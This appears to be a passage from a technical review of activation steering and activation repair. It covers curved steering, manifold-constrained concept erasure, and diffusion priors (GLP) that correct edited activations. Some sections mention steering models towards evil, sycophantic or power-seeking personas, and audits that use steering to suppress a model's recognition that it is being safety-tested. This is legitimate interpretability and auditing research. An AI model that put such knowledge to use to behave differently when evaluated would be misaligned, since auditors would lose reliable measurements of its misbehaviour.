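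### Curveball steering

Both spline studies used properties with many known values. The method in *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only two sets of activations, like steering by mean difference. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which amounts to running PCA on an activation's numbers and their products together.

On the toy network's circle, for example, $h_1^2 + h_2^2$ always equals 25. PCA drops this combination because it doesn't vary, so the steering target along the remaining components includes no change in the distance from the origin. Curveball steering adds the direction between the two class means in this new space, then computes an activation that approximately matches the resulting components, since an exact match may not exist. It also adds back the part of the original activation that the components didn't capture.

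Raval and colleagues tested how curvature affects steering, using artificial data from patches of a sphere with radius $10/\kappa$ in a 512-dimensional space. When $\kappa$ was below 2, straight and curved steering performed about equally. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, and above 10, curved steering left them about a third as far away as straight steering did. The steering steps were up to 20 units long, which is twenty times the radius at $\kappa = 10$, so the result depends on step length as well as curvature.

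To estimate curvature in language models, they divide the shortest distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance, and interpret ratios far from 1 as evidence that the activation space isn't flat. But as they define the ratio, the first distance is in activation units and the second is in the units of an autoencoder's compressed space. If the decoder tripled every distance, the ratio would be 3 even for a flat surface. Variation in the ratio between regions is better evidence of curvature than its average size.

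In 16 comparisons on two small models, Curveball steering had the larger effect in 10, straight steering had the larger effect in 5, and one was a tie. In Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But in the same model, it raised the rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for straight steering. These tests measured how much the behaviour changed, so they don't show whether Curveball steering's edits were more natural.

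### Erasing a concept along the surface

Researchers can also estimate the surface separately around each activation, as Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) do in *MANCE* to remove one concept while preserving other concepts. Their manifold constraint hypothesis is that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold do less damage to other concepts.

Their method trains a classifier to detect the concept and computes the direction $u$ in which its prediction changes fastest. It then estimates the surface as the local PCA residual does, from the main directions in which the nearest natural activations vary. With these directions as the columns of $B$, the edit follows

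$$d = B\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,B^\top u$$

where the numbers in $\sigma$ measure how much the neighbours vary along each direction. This removes the part of $u$ that leaves the estimated surface and gives more weight to directions with more natural variation. The method takes a step no longer than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours, finds new neighbours and repeats.

Each step must be limited because a flat approximation is accurate only near the point where it is made. At the toy network's singular activation, $(-3, 4)$, the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ is tangent to the circle. A step of 1 in this direction ends 0.1 outside the circle. The DAS edit described at the start was a step of 5 in the same direction, and it ended 2.1 outside.

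Avitan and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 13 language models and three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. For gender, the concept to preserve was a person's profession. They compared their full method with a version that followed $u$ without projecting it. Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained classifier for the erased concept minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, in percentage points.

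| Largest allowed fall in accuracy on the preserved concept | Constrained: cases within the limit | Constrained: leakage | Unconstrained: cases within the limit | Unconstrained: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 39 | 1.6 | 20 of 39 | 5.7 |
| 3 points | 37 of 39 | 0.0 | 30 of 39 | 9.8 |
| 10 points | 39 of 39 | 0.0 | 33 of 39 | 9.8 |

The constrained version removed more of the concept and stayed within the limit more often. The averages cover only the cases within each limit, so leakage can rise when a looser limit admits harder cases.

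The manifold constraint may not fully explain the gain that Avitan and colleagues attribute to it, because the unconstrained version also replaced the individual limit on each step with one fixed multiplier. Some of its steps may therefore have been too long. Giving both versions the same step lengths would be a fairer test. They also judged the edits only with classifiers and didn't run the language models onward from the edited activations. The results support the claim that the constrained method preserves the tested information better, but they don't show that later layers process its edits normally.

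### What a fitted surface depends on

In most of these tasks, the researcher knows the short list of possible values in advance, and the model's answer is one of them. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as refusal or sycophancy may be harder to describe this way. They also studied only the next token and left edits to intermediate steps of a computation for future work.

A curve is sometimes fitted to little data. The letters task had 48 prompts for 24 letters, so each centroid averaged about two activations. No prompt has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the activation curve and the output curve are both interpolated there. A low energy at such a point means the interpolated activation produced an output close to the interpolated one.

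Averages also hide differences between prompts. When Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, Llama 3.1 70B's activations formed a series of circles, and the model was less certain on the circles for larger numbers. A single curve through the overall averages mixes these levels of certainty. It also gives every edited activation the same values in the fitted components, whatever the prompt, so edited activations would vary less than natural ones.

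### When a straight line is enough

A straight line between two points on a curve departs from it by roughly

$$\frac{c^2}{8R}$$

where $c$ is the length of the line and $R$ is the curve's radius at that point. Halving the length of an edit therefore cuts the departure to about a quarter. If the result is smaller than the ordinary scatter of natural activations around the curve, fitting the curve is unlikely to help.

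The shape of the path also doesn't matter if the researcher uses only its endpoint, because both steering formulas give the target centroid at $t = 1$. For example, an edit from singular to plural usually needs no intermediate values, so only the endpoint has to be plausible. A curve is useful for partial edits and for properties with many values, but it offers little guidance beyond the last value in the data.

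Simple methods also did well in several of these experiments. In Avitan and colleagues' tests, linear erasure had already removed sycophancy, so the curved method could not improve on it. Before fitting a surface, a researcher can steer halfway along a straight line and compare the result with activations from inputs that have the intermediate value. If the two are close, the straight line is adequate for that edit.

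Anthropic's audits have no obvious intermediate values to check against. To fit a curve for test recognition, a researcher would first need scenarios ranked by how strongly the model represents them as tests. Without that ranking, the researcher needs a description of natural activations that doesn't depend on labels, which is one reason to consider correcting edits with a diffusion model.

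## Repairing edited activations with generative models

A second network trained on natural activations can correct an edit without labels. The researcher edits the activation as usual and passes the result through this network. The original model's remaining layers then compute from the corrected activation.

### Autoencoders as projections

The simplest network for repairing an edited activation $\hat h$ is an autoencoder. With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the repaired activation is $D(E(\hat h))$. This helps only if the decoder can't produce every possible activation. Oozeer and colleagues take the set of activations that their decoder can produce as the activation manifold. In the toy network, a decoder could treat a single number as an angle and return the point at that angle on the circle, so every repaired activation would lie on the circle.

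The decoded point's position on the circle is less certain. The encoder was trained only on points on the circle, so its training does not determine which angle it gives to the DAS edit at $(1, 7)$. The decoded point could be far from the nearest natural activation and could even belong to a singular subject.

An SAE changes natural activations as well as edited ones. Luo and colleagues took 2,048 passages of web text and replaced Llama 8B's activations at every ordinary token with SAE reconstructions. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.198. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, perplexity rose by about 22% from reconstruction alone.

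The method described earlier, which adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation, avoids this drawback. But it can't repair an activation that is already unnatural, because it keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and whatever made the activation unnatural may lie in that part.

### A diffusion model of activations

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In February 2026, Luo and colleagues introduced the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model of a language model's activations. They trained each version on one billion residual stream activations, collected by running Llama 1B or Llama 8B on web documents of up to 2,048 tokens. Most versions cover only the middle layer.

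Training uses an objective called flow matching. Let $z_0$ be a natural activation after standardisation, which gives each of its numbers a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each training step draws a noise vector $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two vectors:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $z_t$ moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with velocity $\varepsilon - z_0$. A network $u_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture and the noise level by minimising

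$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u_\theta(z_t, t) - (\varepsilon - z_0)\big\|^2$$

Many pairs of activation and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is their average velocity, weighted by how likely each pair is. To predict this average well, a model must learn which activations are common. To generate an activation, the researcher starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and repeatedly steps against the predicted velocity until $t = 0$.

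The network is a stack of MLP blocks like those in Llama 3, with residual connections. The noise level scales the gate in each block. Each block is twice as wide as the activation, because narrower networks generated poor samples in early experiments. The network has no attention layers, since the GLP models one token's activation at a time. It also receives no description of the text the activation came from. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 processor. The largest GLP for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model whose middle layer it models.

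Luo and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance between generated and real activations. The table compares the results with the earlier figures for SAE reconstructions and for the floor, which is the distance between two real samples.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Another real sample | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Samples from the best GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

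The comparison puts the GLP at a disadvantage, because it generated its samples from pure noise while the SAE started from real activations. For Llama 1B, the GLP still came much closer to the floor. For Llama 8B, its distance above the floor was 3.3, less than a quarter below the SAE's 4.3. Luo and colleagues call the 8B samples nearly indistinguishable from real activations, partly because the two overlap in a plot of the two main directions of variation. This is a weak test, because the SAE's reconstructions also overlap with real activations in such a plot.

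The Llama 1B distance fell from 0.68 to 0.53 as the GLP grew from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. Across these models, the training loss followed

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

where $C$ is the amount of training computation. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can tell exactly which noise went into a mixture. Halving the rest of the loss takes about 60 times as much computation. Steering results improved along with the loss, so the 8B prior would probably gain from more training, at considerable cost.

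One GLP covered all 16 layers of Llama 1B and received the layer number as an extra input. Its Fréchet distance at the middle layer was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a GLP trained on that layer alone.

### The repair, step by step

To repair an edit, Luo and colleagues adapted SDEdit, a method that makes crudely edited images look realistic:

1. Edit the activation, for example by adding a steering vector.
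2. Standardise the result with the mean and standard deviation of natural activations.
3. Mix it with fresh noise at level $t_0 = 0.5$, which gives half the edited activation plus half the noise.
4. Denoise the mixture by following the predicted velocity back to $t = 0$, over 20 evenly spaced noise levels.
5. Undo the standardisation and pass the activation to the next layer.

The noise matters because the network has trained only on natural activations mixed with noise. An edited activation may be unlike any natural one, but noise obscures the difference. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

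We can follow the procedure in the toy network if natural activations cover the circle evenly. Each coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.54, so the DAS edit at $(1, 7)$ becomes $(0.28, 1.98)$ after standardisation. If the noise is $(0.6, -0.4)$, the mixture is

$$0.5\,(0.28, 1.98) + 0.5\,(0.6, -0.4) = (0.44, 0.79)$$

A perfect denoiser moves this point straight outwards from the centre to the circle. In the original units, the point ends at $(2.4, 4.4)$, where $z = 3.7$ and the network outputs "are".

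Suppose the noise is $(-1.5, -0.5)$ instead. The mixture is $(-0.61, 0.74)$, and denoising ends at $(-3.2, 3.9)$, almost back at the singular activation $(-3, 4)$, so the network outputs "is". About one noise draw in five would have this outcome. Both repaired activations lie exactly on the circle, so we can't tell from their distance to natural activations that one repair kept the plural and the other lost it.

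### What survives the noise

How much of an edit survives depends on its direction. Suppose that natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution and have standard deviation $s$ along some direction after standardisation. (This can differ greatly from one, because the coordinates are correlated.) If an edit puts the activation at $a$ along that direction, a perfect denoiser returns

$$a' = \frac{s\,\big((1-t_0)\,a + t_0\,\varepsilon\big)}{\sqrt{(1-t_0)^2 s^2 + t_0^2}}$$

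The average share of $a$ that remains is then:

| Natural spread $s$ | $t_0 = 0.3$ | $t_0 = 0.5$ | $t_0 = 0.7$ | $t_0 = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 92% | 71% | 39% | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

At noise level 0.5, the repair shrinks a departure of 20 natural standard deviations to about 2 in a direction where the natural spread is 0.1. This is desirable if the departure was an accident of the edit, but if the network encodes the edited property in a direction with so little natural spread, the repair also removes most of the edit. Where the spread is 10, a departure of 5 standard deviations passes through almost unchanged, although no natural activation lies there. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a good model can also pull edits onto curves, as in the toy example. The calculation still suggests that one noise level won't suit every edit.

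When Luo and colleagues noised unedited activations to level 0.5 and then denoised them, Llama 8B's loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, which neither method was trained on, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. Luo and colleagues describe the noise as a bottleneck, comparable to the SAE's limit on active features.

However, the two bottlenecks aren't matched. The GLP starts from a noisy copy of the whole activation, from which a feature spread over many coordinates is easy to recover. If a feature moves 400 coordinates by 0.2 standard deviations each, the total movement is four times as large as the noise in that direction. The increase in loss also depends on the chosen noise level, because with no noise the method would return the original activation and the loss wouldn't rise. The small increase at 0.5 is good evidence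 that the repair does little general damage, but weaker evidence that the GLP describes activations better than the SAE.

### Effects on steering

Luo and colleagues tested the repair on activations steered with sentiment vectors, SAE feature vectors, and persona vectors, which make a model act evil or sycophantic, or invent facts. For each kind of vector, they varied the steering strength and plotted how strongly the text expressed the concept against its fluency. Language models graded most of the outputs.

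The repair improved this trade-off in all three tests. It helped most when the sentiment vector was at least as long as the average activation. For 500 randomly chosen SAE features, the repair made steered text match the features' descriptions better at the same fluency. This suggests that some apparent failures of SAE steering come from unnatural activations rather than wrong descriptions.

The repair must have done more than weaken each edit. It must also have removed something harmful, because its results were better than the trade-off that ordinary steering follows at lower strengths. But the scores measure only the text. In one sentiment example, ordinary steering made the model continue a sentence about government plans with an endless number, "1,000,000,000,000". After a stronger edit and a repair, the model wrote about a railway line "1,000km long", which is far more fluent but no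 more positive.

The persona results have a similar gap. A repair could replace a damaged activation with one typical of menacing prose, and the text would then score well for both evil and fluency. Testing whether the model had entered the state it enters when it adopts an evil persona would require comparing the repaired activations with those from a prompt that elicits the persona. The text was also still poor in places. The matched examples that Luo and colleagues show for this persona scored 34 out of 100 for fluency.

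### Models that learn the edit itself

A generative model can also make the edit. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, trained a flow model that receives a written description of the wanted behaviour, along with the layer and token position. Let $F_c^{s \to t}$ be the map that follows the flow for description $c$ from noise level $s$ to noise level $t$. To edit an activation, they run the flow towards noise under a description of the source and back under a description of the target:

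$$\hat h = F_{target}^{t_0 \to 0}\big(F_{source}^{0 \to t_0}(h)\big)$$

This method adds no random noise. If the two descriptions are the same, the steps cancel and leave an unedited activation unchanged, apart from numerical error. The method also comes close to the class standard, because the model learns how activations are distributed given a description. But the class is defined by labels on training text, such as "sycophantic", and text with that label may differ from other text in more ways than sycophancy.

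Shi and colleagues trained one generative model for each of three language models and used it for every behaviour. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, their method scored 78 out of 100 for eliciting personas, compared with 55 for the best of four other methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, its lead over mean-difference steering was only about one point. These averages exclude replies that a grader found incoherent, so they don't reflect how often steering made replies incoherent. The experiments measured text and labels but not distances from natural activations.

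*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow that starts from the unsteered activation and ends at the steered one, without noise. A network computes each of three steps from the current activation and a description of the concept. Its attention layer makes the change at one position depend on earlier positions, which Luo and colleagues' repair can't do. The AxBench benchmark combines scores for concept, fluency and following the instruction into one score from 0 to 2. On concepts absent from training, the method scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. With Gemma-2-9B the scores were closer, at 1.113 and 1.091.

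These results are strong for steering, but the method has no prior on natural activations. Its training rewards the desired text, as the usual DAS loss does, so the method could exploit a hidden pathway in the same way. Jin and colleagues observe that the learned paths curve and differ between tokens, and suggest common assumptions about the geometry of activations may be incomplete. But the paths describe which edits work, and natural activations need not lie along them. A version limited to one step still scored 0.837.

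Another way to model context is to predict activations from earlier ones. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained models on 500,000 prompts to predict the average activation of Qwen3.5-9B's answer from its activations on the prompt. Because the language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, one version uses a flow to predict the distribution of these averages. Its predictions varied 1.3 times as much as the real averages on new prompts from the same dataset, and more than 1.8 times as much on two other datasets. A Gaussian was about as accurate as the flow on the original dataset. These models predict an average over a whole answer and can't repair a single token, but a similar model for single positions could test whether an edited activation suits its context.

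### When the repair changes the result by itself

The clearest evidence on what a repair adds comes from work on a protein language model. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained a GLP on activations from ESM-2, a language model whose tokens are amino acids. They then rewrote proteins in 30 rounds. In each round, they masked a tenth of the positions, steered the activations there, repaired them at noise level 0.7, and sampled new amino acids. For comparison, they also ran the procedure without the repair.

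They also ran both versions without steering. The table gives the change in a protein's hydrophobicity score. This score has a standard deviation of 0.46 across the proteins used to build the steering vector.

| Starting proteins | Rewriting only | Rewriting and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Low hydrophobicity | +0.35 | +1.15 |
| High hydrophobicity | −0.28 | +0.54 |

Rewriting alone moved both groups towards the middle. The repair raised hydrophobicity in both by about 0.8 more, or 1.8 standard deviations, although nobody had steered towards it. A researcher who steered towards higher hydrophobicity and compared the repaired results only with the starting proteins would have wrongly attributed this shift to the steering vector.

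The repair produced no such shift in electric charge, but only because the proteins lost similar amounts of positively and negatively charged amino acids. Checking only the edited property would not have revealed these losses.

Hinjos and Urcelay subtracted the effect of steering down from the effect of steering up to separate steering from this drift. At a medium strength, the difference in hydrophobicity was 0.08 without the repair and 1.58 with it, so the direction of steering did matter. It is less clear why the repair increased the difference so much. The GLP seems to have learned from complete sequences, but the repair acted on masked positions, whose activations normally represent a still undecided amino acid. The repair may have turned these activations into ones typical of particular amino acids, with the steering vector influencing which amino acids. The repaired activations would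 then be natural in general but wrong for a masked position.

In another experiment, they tried to produce helices, a common protein structure, by setting an SAE feature to a high value. The share of each protein in helices was 0.54 without the feature edit or the repair, and 0.77 with the repair alone. Adding the feature edit never raised it above 0.80, so most of the gain came from the GLP repair.

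The repair made activations look more natural by the GLP's own measure. Its prediction loss averaged 0.87 on unsteered activations and 1.74 after the strongest steering, and one repair brought it down to 0.94. Because the same model made the repair and scored it, this is more a check that the procedure worked as designed than an independent test. The improvement also disappeared once ESM-2 had chosen new amino acids and computed its activations from the finished sequence. That isn't a problem for experiments that read the output immediately after an edit, but it might be for long steered responses.

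### Checking a repaired activation

The most useful control is to repair the unedited activation with the same noise. If $R$ is the repair and $y$ the measured output, the effect to report is

$$y\big(R(h + v, \varepsilon)\big) - y\big(R(h, \varepsilon)\big)$$

In the toy network, the noise $(0.6, -0.4)$ turned the DAS edit into a natural activation with $z = 3.7$. The same noise turns the unedited singular activation into $(-1.6, 4.7)$, where $z = 0.4$, so the network outputs "are" even without the edit. The edit still accounts for a rise of 3.3 in $z$, but the change of verb is not evidence of the edit's effect. The random edits suggested earlier are still needed, because a damaged activation may drift in a different direction from an intact one.

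Anthropic's audits would need the same comparison. The training data for a prior trained on web text probably includes few activations in which a model recognises a safety test, so repairing even an unsteered run might suppress that recognition. Auditors who repair steered activations should therefore also measure misbehaviour with repair alone, with steering alone, and with neither.

The researcher should also repeat the repair at several noise levels and with several noise draws. At level 1 nothing of the edit is left, so any effect comes from the prior. An edit that works at low levels and fades gradually is more convincing than one that works only at high levels. In the toy network, with noise of $(0.6, -0.4)$ at level 0.1, the repaired edit gives "are" and the repaired base gives "is", as they should. Real generative models may need more noise, because at low levels they have to denoise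 inputs unlike any they were trained on.

The repair should also preserve the plural, the tense and the topic of the sentence. The earlier test with pairs of sentences that differ only in number can help check this. The repaired activation should be closer to that of its own plural counterpart than to those of other plural sentences. In the toy example, even the successful repair, at $(2.4, 4.4)$, is 2.1 away from the counterpart at $(4, 3)$. It is a natural plural activation, but perhaps not the one the researcher wanted.

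Checking whether a repaired activation is natural requires a measure that the repair didn't use, such as the distance to held-out activations of the intended class. The tests on later layers still apply. Edits that work through hidden pathways can lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes do, so a repair might preserve the misleading edits and alter the genuine ones.

The problem of context remains. In the earlier example of "This key", the GLP could return a typical activation for a plural noun that is still inconsistent with "This". Luo and colleagues acknowledge that modelling single tokens is a limitation. When they repaired every token of web text separately, the loss rose by only 0.051, which suggests that independent repairs don't conflict much when the activations are already consistent with one another. After an edit to one position, the activations may no longer be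 consistent, and repairing each position separately cannot detect the conflict.
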